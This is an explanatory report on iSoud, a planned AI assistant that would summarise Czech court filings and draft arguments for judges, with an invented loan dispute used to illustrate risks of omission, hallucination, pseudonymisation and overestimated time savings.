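# iSoud, the planned AI assistant for Czech judges

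## What has been announced, and by whom

iSoud is a planned AI assistant for judges in the Czech Republic. Its users would upload the filings in a court case. The system would then summarise them and prepare material for the judge's ruling, the binding decision that settles the outcome and usually gives written reasons for it. Roman Horáček, a vice-president of the High Court in Prague, presents the project in public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from one short news item. It appeared in October 2026 on Lupa.cz, a Czech news site about the internet, after Horáček had spoken about iSoud at a conference called "AI v justici" (AI in the justice system). Judges could begin using the system within months, reported Brejlová, in *V řádu měsíců by v Česku mohl začít fungovat nový AI systém*.

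The headline of that report ends with "Budou s ním tvořit rozsudky" (judges will create judgments with it). The text describes a more modest role, in which iSoud helps judges prepare *podklady* (supporting papers, here called draft material). Unlike a judgment, draft material has no legal force unless a judge adopts it. Still, the headline exaggerates less than it seems to. In the project's own presentation, as Brejlová describes it, the judge reads the summary and chooses how to rule, and the system then prepares material to suit that choice. Arguments for a chosen outcome are close to a first draft of a judgment's written reasons. How close depends on the output, and neither the Lupa.cz report nor the High Court's press releases include a sample.

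Horáček expects the system to improve decisions and give judges more time to work on their cases and look up earlier judgments. Brejlová also repeats his estimate, first reported by the legal news site Česká justice, that iSoud could free more than 229,000 hours of judges' work a year. These are a promoter's forecasts, and the report contains no measurements to compare them with.

### The courts and their computers

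The ordinary Czech courts have four levels. Most cases start in a district court. Regional courts hear appeals from the district courts and try some kinds of case at first instance, such as insolvencies and many company disputes. The two high courts, in Prague and Olomouc, hear appeals against the regional courts' first-instance decisions. The Supreme Court in Brno is the highest level and mainly reviews questions of law. (Administrative cases have their own top court, and the Constitutional Court is outside the hierarchy.) Horáček's project is intended for both first-instance and appeal judges, so its potential users range from district court judges to high court judges.

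A high court does not run the computer systems of the courts below it. The Ministry of Justice provides much of the shared technology. When an association asked the High Court in Prague in May 2026 about an AI chat tool available to the courts, the court replied that the ministry's IT department had launched it and referred further questions to the ministry (Vrchní soud v Praze, 2026). Horáček can therefore develop and promote an assistant, but providing it to judges across the country would in practice need the ministry's cooperation.

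The courts' shared technology is patchy. *Digitalisation Delayed, Justice Denied?* (2025), by the Czech advocacy group League of Human Rights, attributes the slow digitalisation of the courts to the lack of a unified electronic case file and a fragmented IT infrastructure. Speakers at a High Court conference in June 2026 worried that the electronic file, in preparation for years, might be out of date before it was finished. The lack of a single national file for iSoud to read from probably explains why, as its makers present it, a user starts by uploading documents. According to Nejvyšší soud's *Petr Šuk*, the Supreme Court's vice-president still credited the courts with very good results on speed and efficiency at the launch of the ministry's statistical report for 2025, while asking for more modern technology and stable funding. Supporters are offering iSoud as an improvement to a system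 that works, so any errors it introduced would be a real loss.

iSoud relies on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar products of this kind. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before, and it can write just as fluently when the content is wrong. AI tells you what is probable, not what is true, warned Malý (2025), in *Umělá inteligence v českém soudnictví*, a slide presentation on AI in the Czech courts. When a model presents a false statement or an invented source as real, specialists call the result a hallucination. In a court the typical example is a citation of a judgment that does not exist.

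### From CENDAI to iSoud

The project grew out of the Centre for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary (CENDAI), which Horáček founded in early 2025. That November, the High Court announced that the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence had named CENDAI its project of the year, on the votes of a twenty-member jury and the public. The release, Vrchní soud v Praze's *CENDAI získalo ocenění Projekt roku v soutěži osobnosti.ai* (2025), also described the centre's purpose. CENDAI was to raise awareness of AI among court staff, study how courts might use it, identify the risks of introducing it, and help protect courts against deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images that someone might submit as evidence. The release did not list building software for judges among these aims. The award shows that the centre was known in the Czech AI scene, but it is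 not evidence about iSoud, which Horáček had not yet presented under any name in the High Court's published announcements.

A month later, on 4 December 2025, the High Court's president, Luboš Dörfl, told a meeting of senior court officials in Olomouc that the court was planning its own pilot project with Goethe University Frankfurt to automate more of the courts' routine procedures with AI. The project was due to start in 2026. The Ministry of Justice would receive the results of the test phase and assess whether the courts could adopt AI safely and effectively, according to Vrchní soud v Praze's *Tisková zpráva k výsledkům zasedání justičního grémia dne 4.12.2025* (2025). In the announcement, the court did not name the system or describe what it would do with a case.

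On 16 June 2026, the High Court, CENDAI and the Judicial Academy, which trains judges, held a conference in Prague. The programme, Vrchní soud v Praze's *AI & Justice “Rok poté”* (2026), gave Horáček twenty minutes on "Systém iSoudce". The court's summary of the day, Vrchní soud v Praze's *Umělá inteligence v justici* (2026), describes iSoudce as a system under test that uses modern technology to support judges' work, and gives no other details about it. It covers principles much more fully. On a panel, Horáček, Justice Minister Jeroným Tejc, the president of the Supreme Court and the government's AI commissioner agreed that final decisions on people's rights and duties must stay with judges alone, and that a court cannot pass responsibility for its decisions to a tool or to the company behind it.

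Ivan Habernal, one of the speakers and a professor at Ruhr University Bochum who studies how computers process legal language, came away worried. He afterwards listed the problems: laypeople building systems quickly, dependence on companies' cloud-based models, severe hallucinations and no rigorous evaluation. "We must do better," he concluded in *AI is miles away from being a reliable tool in courts* (2026), an article from RC Trust, the research centre to which he belongs. He named no product, and companies and court assistants had also shown AI projects that day, so nobody can fairly treat his remarks as a verdict on iSoud. He also works on a competing approach to the same task. His criticism does set out what a court should ask of any such tool before using it. So far, iSoud's makers have published nothing in the court's releases that would answer his point about evaluation.

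By October the name was iSoud, two letters shorter than the earlier one (*soudce* means judge, *soud* means court). No source states that the two names belong to one project, but the same person presented both, four months apart, as AI support for judges, which suggests that they do. The simplest explanation is that the project was renamed. If so, the system was already being tested by June, which makes a start "within months" more plausible than it would be for a new idea.

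The Frankfurt pilot is harder to identify, because the High Court is also involved in a research project called UX4TRIAL. Habernal presented it at the June conference, in a separate slot from iSoudce. Its researchers study how judges and their assistants work and are preparing a prototype that would write draft decisions for appeal courts to the users' requirements. This is close to what Horáček wants from iSoud, so the two are easy to confuse. UX4TRIAL also has a link to Frankfurt through Tomáš Koref, a doctoral student enrolled jointly at Charles University in Prague and Goethe University Frankfurt, who leads a student team that works with the High Court on the project, according to Charles University Faculty of Law's *Tomáš Koref's Remarkable Achievement*. But Sabine Wehnert, who heads UX4TRIAL, is a researcher in Bochum, according to RC Trust's *Building legal AI people can actually trust*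 (2026). Dörfl's pilot may have been an early stage of UX4TRIAL or something else, and nothing published ties it to iSoud.

The December plan included a review, with testing first and then a decision by the ministry. If iSoud is a different project, that promise does not cover it, and the High Court has announced no equivalent.

### AI tools the courts already have

iSoud would not be the first language model in Czech courts. On 20 February 2025 the ministry gave the whole justice sector access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant that can summarise, translate and draft text. It had 2,842 active users in August 2025, according to Malý. The courts use it in a protected environment where staff may enter non-public information, though not what the ministry classes as especially sensitive. For other assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, staff can request an exemption, and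 then only for public information. The ministry was also testing 33 licences for a paid version of Copilot that works inside Word and other office programs.

A judge with Copilot can already ask for a summary of a long document. iSoud would add a process that takes the claim and the defence in a lawsuit and produces arguments for a chosen result. It would also need to handle the contents of real case files, so the ministry's rules on sensitive information would be relevant.

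Horáček's circle has also produced two other projects. In May 2026 the ministry and the High Court presented IDatabáze, a searchable collection of high court decisions, and Čenda, a chatbot for the public. CENDAI worked with them on both. IDatabáze held 18,121 decisions at its launch, 6,314 of them from insolvency work, according to the slides for Vrchní soud v Praze's *Tisková konference za účasti ministra spravedlnosti* (2026). The public sees anonymised texts on company law, contracts and other obligations, bills of exchange, unfair competition and intellectual property, while judges see the originals and the insolvency decisions as well. The High Court wants IDatabáze to make rulings faster and more consistent, and the slides describe it as a foundation for AI tools such as contextual search. It would be useful to an assistant that could look up real judgments there, but whether iSoud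 does so is not public.

Čenda helps people find their way through court procedure. *Dva nové AI projekty otevírají justici občanům*, published by Vrchní soud v Praze, explains that it draws first on official government websites and uses a general language model when they offer no answer. The court stresses that Čenda does not give legal advice. Horáček told Lupa.cz that it was built with Lovable, a service that creates applications from descriptions in ordinary language, and runs on Anthropic's model Claude. In the summer the ministry launched a second version, which can recognise messages from people in a mental-health crisis and offer to connect them to a helpline.

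In July 2026 CENDAI's team also opened a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations, including invented citations of judgments and legal literature. The people behind iSoud are clearly aware of the danger, but this doesn't show how their system guards against it.

In early 2026 the Czech Constitutional Court also introduced an AI chatbot for its own case law, the first at any of Europe's highest courts, according to Verfassungsblog's *Giving Answers, Raising Questions* (2026). That chatbot and Čenda both answer questions from people looking for information, while iSoud would work on individual disputes, where a mistake could end up in a ruling against someone.

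### What is still unpublished

As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported that iSoud had launched or which court would try it first. The ministry's main news about the courts in November concerned buildings and budgets. Hospodářské noviny reported in *Skončit má 27 okresních soudů* (2026) that Tejc plans to abolish 27 district courts and merge them into larger ones, saving more than 100 million crowns a year. If the plan goes ahead, some of the first-instance judges Horáček hopes to help could be changing courts at about the time iSoud arrives.

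Several basic facts appear neither in the Lupa.cz report nor in the High Court's press releases:

- The supplier of the language model, and where the model runs. The project's description mentions a provider that receives only pseudonymised text, in which stand-ins replace names and other identifying details, but it does not identify the company. Čenda's use of Claude does not settle the matter, since a chatbot for general questions has very different security needs.
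- The cost, who pays it, and whether anyone has signed a contract or held a tender.
- Who owns iSoud and would fix it when it fails. CENDAI, the High Court and the ministry are all candidates, and the court's releases leave even CENDAI's legal form and budget open.
- The test results. The court wrote in June that iSoudce was under test, without giving the number of judges or cases involved, or how often the output was wrong.
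- Whether the ministry has approved the system for use with real case files.
- A start date. "Within months", written in October 2026, could mean that winter or well into 2027.

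## How iSoud is meant to turn a case file into draft material

Brejlová relays the project's own account of the workflow. The system extracts the text of the filings and replaces the names with stand-ins, and the language model then summarises the filings. After the model has written material for the outcome the judge chose, the system restores the real names. This order is partly a reconstruction, because Brejlová does not report when the names are replaced. If the makers' description is correct, this must happen before the text is sent to the company that runs the model.

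This case is invented, and nobody has run it through iSoud. In December 2021 Marie Dvořáková lends Petr Navrátil, a village vet, 240,000 crowns to re-equip his surgery after a fire. The loan is due on 30 June 2022, but he doesn't repay it. In February 2026 she sues. Navrátil's lawyer replies that the claim is time-barred, meaning that she sued too late. The ordinary limitation period in the Czech Civil Code is three years, so it ran out at the start of July 2025.

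Dvořáková's lawyer, however, has attached a photograph of a handwritten letter from September 2023, in which Navrátil writes that he still owes her the 240,000 crowns. A written acknowledgement of a debt starts a new ten-year limitation period. If the letter is genuine and concerns this loan, she sued more than seven years before the deadline. Her lawyer mentions the letter only in half a sentence near the end of the claim ("the defendant has never disputed the debt, see annex 4"), and the defence does not mention it.

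### Upload and text extraction

Brejlová says a first-instance judge might upload the claim and the defence, and an appeal judge the first court's judgment and the appeal. These are examples, so the system may accept other documents. It would need to, because much of the evidence in a civil case comes out at the hearing, after both sides have filed. If Navrátil testifies that his letter was about a different debt, neither the claim nor the defence will contain that, and material based on them will miss the main dispute unless someone also uploads the record of the hearing. A user can also forget to upload annex 4, the letter itself, and no later step can recover it.

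An appeal starts from a judgment, which is already one judge's selection from the file, so a summary of it is a summary of a summary. Dvořáková's lawyer would certainly complain on appeal about an ignored letter, but someone without a lawyer might not know that the letter mattered.

iSoud would next turn the uploads into plain text. This is easy with a text file. For pictures, such as the photographed letter, it would use AI text recognition. Faint scans, stamps and handwriting all cause mistakes, and the extracted text may show no sign of them. For example, if the software dropped a zero and read 240,000 crowns as 24,000, the letter would appear to acknowledge only a tenth of the debt.

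Text recognition also raises a privacy question, because software has to read a photograph before it can mask a name in it. The makers have not published where the recognition runs. If it runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives Navrátil's letter with his name and signature on it. The makers say that the language model's provider gets only pseudonymised text, but that could be true even if another company handled the images.

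### The summary

The model now receives a text in which PERSON_1 lent PERSON_2 some money. It might return this (also invented):

> The claimant seeks 240,000 crowns under a loan due on 30 June 2022. The defendant does not deny receiving the money. He argues that the claim is time-barred because the three-year period ended before the claimant sued in February 2026.

Every sentence in the summary is correct, but it leaves out the letter. The letter is easy to omit because it takes up only one line of an annex and half a sentence of the claim, and neither side has spelled out the legal rule that makes it important. Checking the summary for false statements would not reveal the omission. To notice it, the judge would have to read the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

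### The choice of outcome and the material for it

Brejlová does not report whether the judge enters the chosen outcome with a pair of buttons, in a free-text box or in some other way. Two buttons would not cover every outcome, since a court can also grant part of a claim or award the debt without all the interest.

In the invented case, the judge reads the summary and chooses to dismiss the claim. The model then argues that the debt fell due on 30 June 2022, three years passed and the defendant raised the point, so the claim fails. The reasoning is sound, but the facts are incomplete. If the judge had chosen to grant the claim, the model would have needed a way to defeat the limitation defence. It might have found the letter, or it might have invented a Supreme Court judgment. The same file can therefore produce confident texts for opposite results, and a judge can't tell from their fluency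 which result is right. Whether choosing so early also changes how judges decide is a question for psychology. One simple safeguard would be to make the system also list the best points against the chosen outcome, but Brejlová mentions no such feature.

Finally, the system puts the real names back. If the model has written PERSON_1 where PERSON_2 belongs, the finished text will have the lender repaying the borrower. A reader may catch that in a two-person dispute, but a swapped name in an otherwise well-formed sentence is much harder to spot in a case with six related companies.

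### Four texts that are easy to confuse

People discussing iSoud move quickly between summaries, drafts and judgments. In the invented case they would differ as follows:

| Text | What it would contain | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What Dvořáková wants and how Navrátil answers | None |
| Draft material | Arguments for dismissing the claim, written after the judge chose that outcome | None |
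| Draft ruling | A complete text: the outcome, an order on costs, the reasons and instructions on how to appeal | None until the judge adopts it and the court issues it |
| Ruling | The final text, which may match the draft word for word | Binding, subject to appeal |

iSoud's makers describe only summaries and draft material. A judge could still turn the material into most of a draft ruling by pasting it under a heading and adding the outcome. The June 2026 panel that reserved final decisions for judges also agreed that AI can help with administrative and analytical work, according to the Czech Ministry of Justice (2026). A summary fits the permitted side of that line well enough. Arguments for a chosen result are harder to place. The judge has picked the outcome, but the written reasons are part of the ruling too, and the losing side reads them to decide whether to appeal.

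### An Italian design that works the other way round

JusBuild, a drafting tool for judges, came from a project funded by Italy's Ministry of Justice. Its designers have published far more about it than iSoud's makers have about iSoud. *Enhancing legal document building with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Buffa, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) explains how JusBuild works and reports tests of its parts.

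The tool divides an Italian civil judgment into five sections: the court and parties, the background, the parties' arguments, the reasons and the decision. It divides a collection of past judgments in the same way and turns each section into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Once the first four sections of a new judgment are in place, the tool compares each with the matching sections in the collection. For each past judgment, it adds up the distances between the vectors. If a past judgment lacks a section, the tool uses the largest distance found for that section. The judgments with the smallest totals are treated as the most similar, and the judge sees how those courts worded their decisions.

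JusBuild also gives a language model the closest past judgment as an example and asks it to write a decision section for the new case. Finding real documents and giving them to a model before it writes is called retrieval. The screen shows passages from real judgments separately from generated ones, and the judge can use, edit or ignore either.

In JusBuild the judge writes the reasons and the software suggests the decision, while in iSoud the judge picks the decision and the software supplies the reasons. Buffa and colleagues deliberately left the reasons to the judge because they regard them as the core of judging and different in every case, whereas the wording of a decision tends to follow conventions, for instance on costs. If they are right, iSoud automates the part that most needs a judge. A defender of iSoud could reply that the outcome is what judges must answer for, and that a tool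 which suggests decisions comes closer to making them. This reply has some force, since JusBuild's suggestions include who wins.

The worked example concerns a machinery maker that accuses a repair firm of unfair competition. In the draft reasons, the judge finds the claim unfounded. One generated suggestion also rejects the claim, but defers the claimant's request to publish the judgment in newspapers to a possible separate judgment. In the published extract, the claimant wanted to leave the calculation of damages to separate proceedings, not the newspaper request, so the model seems to have mixed up the two. Another suggestion ends by stating that the outcome is unclear, although the judge's reasons had settled it. Buffa and colleagues note that the generated passages also lack references to case law and legal authorities. They recommend using such passages as scaffolding for the facts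 of a case, not as complete legal argument.

The tests were small. The Italian set had 38 judgments, all on unfair competition, which nine legal experts had labelled by section. JusBuild was quite good at finding useful precedents. The past decision most similar to the real one ranked, on average, between first and second in a list of ten. The researchers scored generated text by how closely its wording matched the real decision, which is a weak test of a legal draft because "the court grants the claim" and "the court rejects the claim" share most of their words. Retrieval improved the generated text on the Italian judgments, but its effect was mixed on a more varied American set. The models were GPT-4o-Mini and Mistral-7B, both far weaker than those available now, so a current model would probably avoid some of these mistakes. Buffa and colleagues also warn that the order of suggestions,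 or the frequent appearance of one type of case, could sway the judge.

### Whether iSoud looks up case law

Nothing published shows that iSoud retrieves case law. Brejlová describes a system that works from uploaded documents. Horáček hopes judges will gain time to look up earlier judgments, which suggests that they will still do the searching themselves, though it doesn't rule out a search function.

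The high courts' IDatabáze, the obvious place to search for precedents, may have needed work first. Techniserv's *Návrh rozvojových požadavků ISDRA* (2026), an offer to extend the courts' software, describes the database as built mainly for members of the public who want a particular decision and already know its file number, court and judge. Judges want to know how colleagues have decided the same issue, so they need to search by content, as does an AI tool that retrieves precedents. Techniserv estimated that analysing the problem and designing a solution would take 18 working days.

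Without retrieval, a model cites judgments from what it absorbed in training, which can lead it to invent citations. The makers could reduce this risk by forbidding citations, but the judge would then have to add the legal authorities by hand. In Dvořáková's case, retrieval could find Supreme Court decisions on what counts as acknowledging a debt. It would not recover her letter, a missing fact from the file, because it searches past judgments.

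### Finding names in Czech text

Software must find a name before it can replace it. Birth numbers, bank accounts and court file numbers have a fixed format, so simple patterns catch most of them. Names are harder to find, especially in Czech, where their endings change with the grammar of the sentence. Petr Navrátil becomes *Petra Navrátila* when someone sues him, *Petru Navrátilovi* when someone lends him money and *Petrem Navrátilem* when someone signs a contract with him. *Petra* is also a woman's first name. *Navrátilova* means "Navrátil's", as in "Navrátil's surgery", while *Navrátilová*, with an accent on the final "a", could be his wife. *Navrátil* is also an ordinary verb form meaning "he returned", which could easily appear in a dispute about a loan.

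Developers usually combine several methods to find what needs masking. A dictionary of word forms traces *Navrátilovi* back to *Navrátil*. A trained model uses the surrounding words to classify a name as a person, a place or a company. Rules handle the fixed patterns. The Slovak justice ministry combines rules, language-processing tools and a trained AI model with human work for the rulings it publishes, according to a talk description from ITAPA, a Slovak technology conference. Slovak is closely related to Czech and has similar endings. iSoud's makers have not announced which methods they use, or whether anyone checks the masked text before it leaves the court. A full check would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

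The Czech courts may already have some of the parts iSoud could use. Slides hosted by Masaryk University, from a September 2025 talk on AI in the Czech courts, list generative AI for anonymising rulings among the ideas under review. Techniserv's offer includes ten working days for connecting the courts' "Anonymizér" to an AI module. No published document links either to iSoud.

If the software replaces 39 mentions of Navrátil with PERSON_2 but misses the fortieth, the recipient can tell who PERSON_2 is. Masking too much is also harmful. Dates help to identify people, but a limitation defence depends almost entirely on them, so if the system hides them, the model cannot work out whether Dvořáková sued in time.

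Putting the names back also brings back the grammar problem. A program that pastes in "Petr Navrátil" for every PERSON_2 will produce broken Czech, because many of those sentences need a different ending on the name. The model also needs the person's gender, since Czech verbs in the past tense show it. Realistic false names of the same gender and grammatical type would help, but if the system failed to change one back, it could slip into a ruling unnoticed, whereas a leftover "PERSON_2" is easy to see.

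### When the facts identify the person

Even if every name in a file is masked, the facts of the case can still identify the people in it. Navrátil's file is about a vet whose surgery burned down shortly before December 2021. A local newspaper would probably have covered the fire, and one search could turn up his name. Public registers also make people easier to identify. The Czech insolvency register publishes debtors' names and many case documents online, so the date and size of a debt may be enough to find someone.

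Lawyers sometimes call this jigsaw identification, because details that are harmless on their own can together identify someone. The New Law Journal reported an English judge's description of an AI tool that picked out combinations of information that might do this. Such a tool could warn a Czech judge before a file leaves the court, but it would need to run inside the court's own systems because it would have to read the file first. If the parties disagreed about what the loan was for, it also couldn't remove the mention of the fire without damaging the case.

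This is why pseudonymisation differs from anonymisation. Pseudonymisation is designed to be reversible, and iSoud depends on that because it must put the names back. Anonymisation means that nobody can reasonably identify the person any more. Destroying the table that links PERSON_2 to Navrátil would not anonymise the text if it still mentioned the vet and the fire.

### Personal data for whom?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information. Whoever holds that information must keep it separate and protect it with technical and organisational measures. For iSoud, the additional information is the original file and the table that matches names to stand-ins. The makers have not explained where the table is kept or who can open it.

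In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a broad view of whether data remain personal for a company that receives only the masked text. It considered pseudonymised data still personal if someone could link them to an individual with additional information, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). That September the EU's Court of Justice gave a more qualified answer in *EDPS v SRB*.

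The CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025) arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors who might be owed compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It first replaced the names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. Several of those affected complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, took up their complaint.

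The Court decided three points that matter for iSoud:

- Personal opinions relate to the people who hold them, so the comments were about their authors, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). By the same reasoning, what Navrátil writes in his defence is information about him, even where he only argues about the law.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The test is whether the recipient can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, as Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* puts it.
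- The organisation that collects the data must still tell people who will receive them. Its duty does not disappear because the data may be anonymous to the recipient, according to De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’*.

The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which is separate from the GDPR. The two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the judgment also guides interpretation of the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

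For a Czech court using iSoud, the text would remain personal data throughout, because the court holds both the file and the names. The GDPR would govern what the court does with the text, including its choice of provider. The court would also have to consider what to tell litigants about that provider. Under the SRB judgment, the fact that the provider sees only codes is a poor reason for telling litigants nothing.

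Whether a file counts as personal data for the provider could change from case to case. A standard claim over an unpaid phone bill may contain nothing that identifies the customer once the names and numbers are removed. Navrátil's file still contains identifying details, and a company that offers AI models with web search has the means to find him. It may not be reasonably likely to do so, since it has little interest in one vet among millions of texts and a contract can forbid it to try. But court filings usually reveal more about a person than a shareholder's comment on a valuation, so even if the comments sent to Deloitte were not personal data for Deloitte, the court should not assume the same of its files. It is safer to treat everything sent to the provider as personal data.

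In its report on a meeting with interested parties after the judgment, the EDPB (2026) left open which of their views its future guidelines would adopt. In July 2026 the board put draft guidelines on anonymisation out for consultation, the first EU-level guidance on that topic since 2014, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

### "Not saved to disk" and "deleted automatically"

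According to Brejlová, the project's description also says that the system does not save files to disk and is supposed to delete records automatically. Both can be true only if "files" and "records" mean different things, since a system that stored nothing would have nothing to delete. The files may be the uploads, held in working memory during processing, and the records may be summaries, drafts or logs of who used the system. The makers have not published a definition of either term or a deadline for deletion.

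iSoud has to store some data while the judge considers the summary, because the judge may not choose an outcome until the next day. Until then, the system needs the table of stand-ins and probably the text as well. If it keeps them only in working memory, a restart erases them and the judge has to upload everything again. Any more durable storage would put some information about the case on a disk.

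Copies can also end up outside the application. Operating systems sometimes move the contents of memory to disk, and error reports and backups can pick up fragments. Commercial model providers often keep inputs for a limited time to detect abuse, unless the contract excludes it. "Not saved to disk" could therefore be true of iSoud's own server while the masked text of Navrátil's defence stayed in a provider's log for a month.

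The courts could test much of this by uploading an invented case containing a unique nonsense word, waiting until the deletion deadline had passed, and searching the servers, logs and backups for the word. To check the provider's side, they would need a contract that sets the storage period and allows an audit. The High Court's published releases about iSoud contain no such test result or contract.

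Deleting everything would also remove the evidence needed to check the software's work. Suppose Dvořáková loses and suspects that the judge never saw her letter. Without the summary, nobody can establish whether the software left the letter out or the judge read about it and was not persuaded. Buffa and colleagues classify JusBuild as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings record-keeping duties, and iSoud may well be high-risk too. The court could keep the summary and the draft material in its own protected systems until the time for an appeal has passed, and still require the model's provider to delete its copy at once.

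## How much judges' time it could save

Brejlová reports that Horáček expects iSoud to free 229,000 hours of judges' work each year, supposedly equal to the yearly capacity of one district court. She gives no method for the estimate, so readers can't tell how many cases Horáček assumed, how many minutes he expected to save in each, or whether he subtracted the time judges would spend checking iSoud's output.

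### What 229,000 hours amounts to

If a full-time judge works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays, the estimate equals the work of about 135 judges. The country has 3,031 judges, according to Novinky's *Zrušíme 27 okresních soudů, oznámil Tejc* (2026), so each would save about 76 hours a year. That is 4.4% of their working time, or 21 minutes per working day.

Saving 21 minutes a day would be a modest gain for judges, who write a great deal. But that average holds only if every judge in the country uses iSoud, including those who try criminal cases and those at the top courts. The project's own examples of uploads are a claim, a defence, a judgment and an appeal, which suggests it is meant mainly for civil disputes. If only one judge in three used the system, each of them would need to save 227 hours a year, or more than an hour every working day, to reach the same total.

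The comparison with a district court is a poor one. The Czech Republic has 86 courts at the district level, including the ten in Prague and the municipal court in Brno. Even if all 3,031 judges worked in those courts, the average court would have 35 judges and about 60,000 judge-hours a year. The true average is lower because many judges sit in the regional, high and supreme courts. So 229,000 hours equals the capacity of at least roughly four average district courts, and only an exceptionally large city court could have close to 135 judges.

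"Capacity" may include everyone who works at the court, such as assistants, clerks and office staff. A district court with 135 employees is plausible. But the comparison would then be between judges' hours and those of all staff. The figure of 229,000 hours could still be right, since the error may lie only in the comparison, but the mismatch is a good reason to ask for the calculation.

### Subtracting the time spent checking

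What matters to a court is the net saving:

**Net saving = number of cases × (drafting time without the tool − time spent using the tool − time spent checking its output)**

Drafting time here means reading the filings and writing the reasons. Using the tool includes finding and uploading documents, choosing an outcome and editing the text it produces. It also includes learning to write prompts, which takes a new user some effort. Malý listed how to do this among the most frequent questions in the Czech courts.

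As an illustration, suppose judges now spend one hour drafting in each of 229,000 cases and iSoud takes over all of that work. This would save 229,000 hours, exactly Horáček's figure, before subtracting any time spent checking.

| Using and checking, per case | Net saving per case | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 229,000 hours |
| 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 171,750 hours |
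| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 114,500 hours |
| 60 minutes | None | None |
| 75 minutes | Loss of 15 minutes | Loss of 57,250 hours |

The top row is unrealistic. According to Vrchní soud v Praze, speakers at the June 2026 conference where Horáček presented iSoudce warned that language models can invent information to satisfy a request, and they called for thorough human checking of the output. If the 229,000 hours already allow for that checking, the table doesn't apply. If they don't, a half-hour check would halve the time saved.

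How long a check takes depends mostly on whether the judge still reads the file. In the invented loan dispute between Dvořáková and Navrátil, a judge without iSoud might need 90 minutes to read the file and three hours to write the reasons, four and a half hours in all.

A judge who trusts the summary might spend 10 minutes reading it, 15 minutes uploading and choosing an outcome, and an hour editing the draft material. That adds up to 1 hour 25 minutes, a saving of just over three hours. But this judge never sees the letter in annex 4 and may dismiss a claim that should succeed.

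A careful judge still reads the whole file first, which takes the same 90 minutes as before. Uploading takes 15 minutes, editing an hour, and checking the facts and citations another half-hour. The total is 3 hours 15 minutes, so the saving shrinks to 1 hour 15 minutes, about 60% less than it first appeared. Reading the file instead of the summary accounts for nearly three-quarters of that loss, and checking the facts and citations for the rest. The summary therefore saves a careful judge little time, and most of the benefit has to come from the writing.

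iSoud may save no time in a routine case. Suppose a judge needs 20 minutes to read a simple file and 20 more to adapt an old judgment to it. If the judge still reads the file, then spends 10 minutes using iSoud and 15 checking its text, the work takes 45 minutes instead of 40. Courts that process many near-identical claims often have good templates already, so iSoud would save them time only if it were faster than using those templates.

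Some drafts will also be useless. In 100 disputes like Dvořáková's, the careful judge saves 125 hours if every draft is good. If one draft in five is so poor that the judge gives up on it after an hour of uploading and checking and then writes the reasons in the usual way, the saving drops to 80 hours, still slightly more than the 76 hours per judge that Horáček's estimate implies. On these invented numbers, a careful judge could therefore reach his figure, but only with about a hundred long, contested cases a year and a tool that produces a good draft in four out of five. The easiest way to save more time is to skip the checking, which is dangerous.

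Czech judges have assistants, and where an assistant writes the first draft today, iSoud would mainly save the assistant's time rather than the judge's. The judge would still have to review the draft, and the review might take longer, because an assistant who has read the file can explain where a fact came from and what they left out.

### What a convincing measurement would need

A court could resolve much of the uncertainty about time savings with an experiment. It would assign cases at random to judges working with or without iSoud and record all the time they spent on each case, including time spent on drafts they threw away. Random assignment matters because judges left to choose would probably use the tool on the cases that suit it.

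The trial would have to be fairly large, because cases differ so much. By a common statistical rule of thumb, each of the two groups being compared needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ expected difference)² cases for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The standard deviation measures how widely the times vary from case to case. If it is three hours and the true saving is 45 minutes, the ratio is four, so the court would need about 256 cases in each group. A pilot with a dozen friendly judges and two cases each could reveal bugs and gather opinions, but it would be too small to show whether the assistant saved 45 minutes per case or no time at all.

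If the trial measured only time, the judge who missed Dvořáková's letter would rank as the most efficient. Someone would therefore also have to compare the quality of the rulings, ideally without knowing which ones involved iSoud.

### Why savings abroad may not carry over

Germany has two well-known assistants for judges, both built for large numbers of similar cases. OLGA, at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, sorts appeals by buyers of diesel cars according to features such as the type of engine, so that judges can handle similar cases together. Frauke, at the local court in Frankfurt, is used for passengers' claims against airlines. It picks out details such as the flight and the delay and helps the judge assemble a judgment from passages that judges have already written.

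These designs reduce different parts of the net-saving formula. OLGA saves time on sorting and searching. Frauke saves time on writing, and its drafts are comparatively quick to check because the judge already knows the standard passages and mainly has to confirm that they fit the flight in question. iSoud's language model would write new text for each case, so the judge would have to check the argument as well as the details. Even a carefully measured saving from Frauke in Frankfurt would therefore be a poor guide to how much time iSoud would save a Czech judge on a case involving a disputed loan and a handwritten letter.

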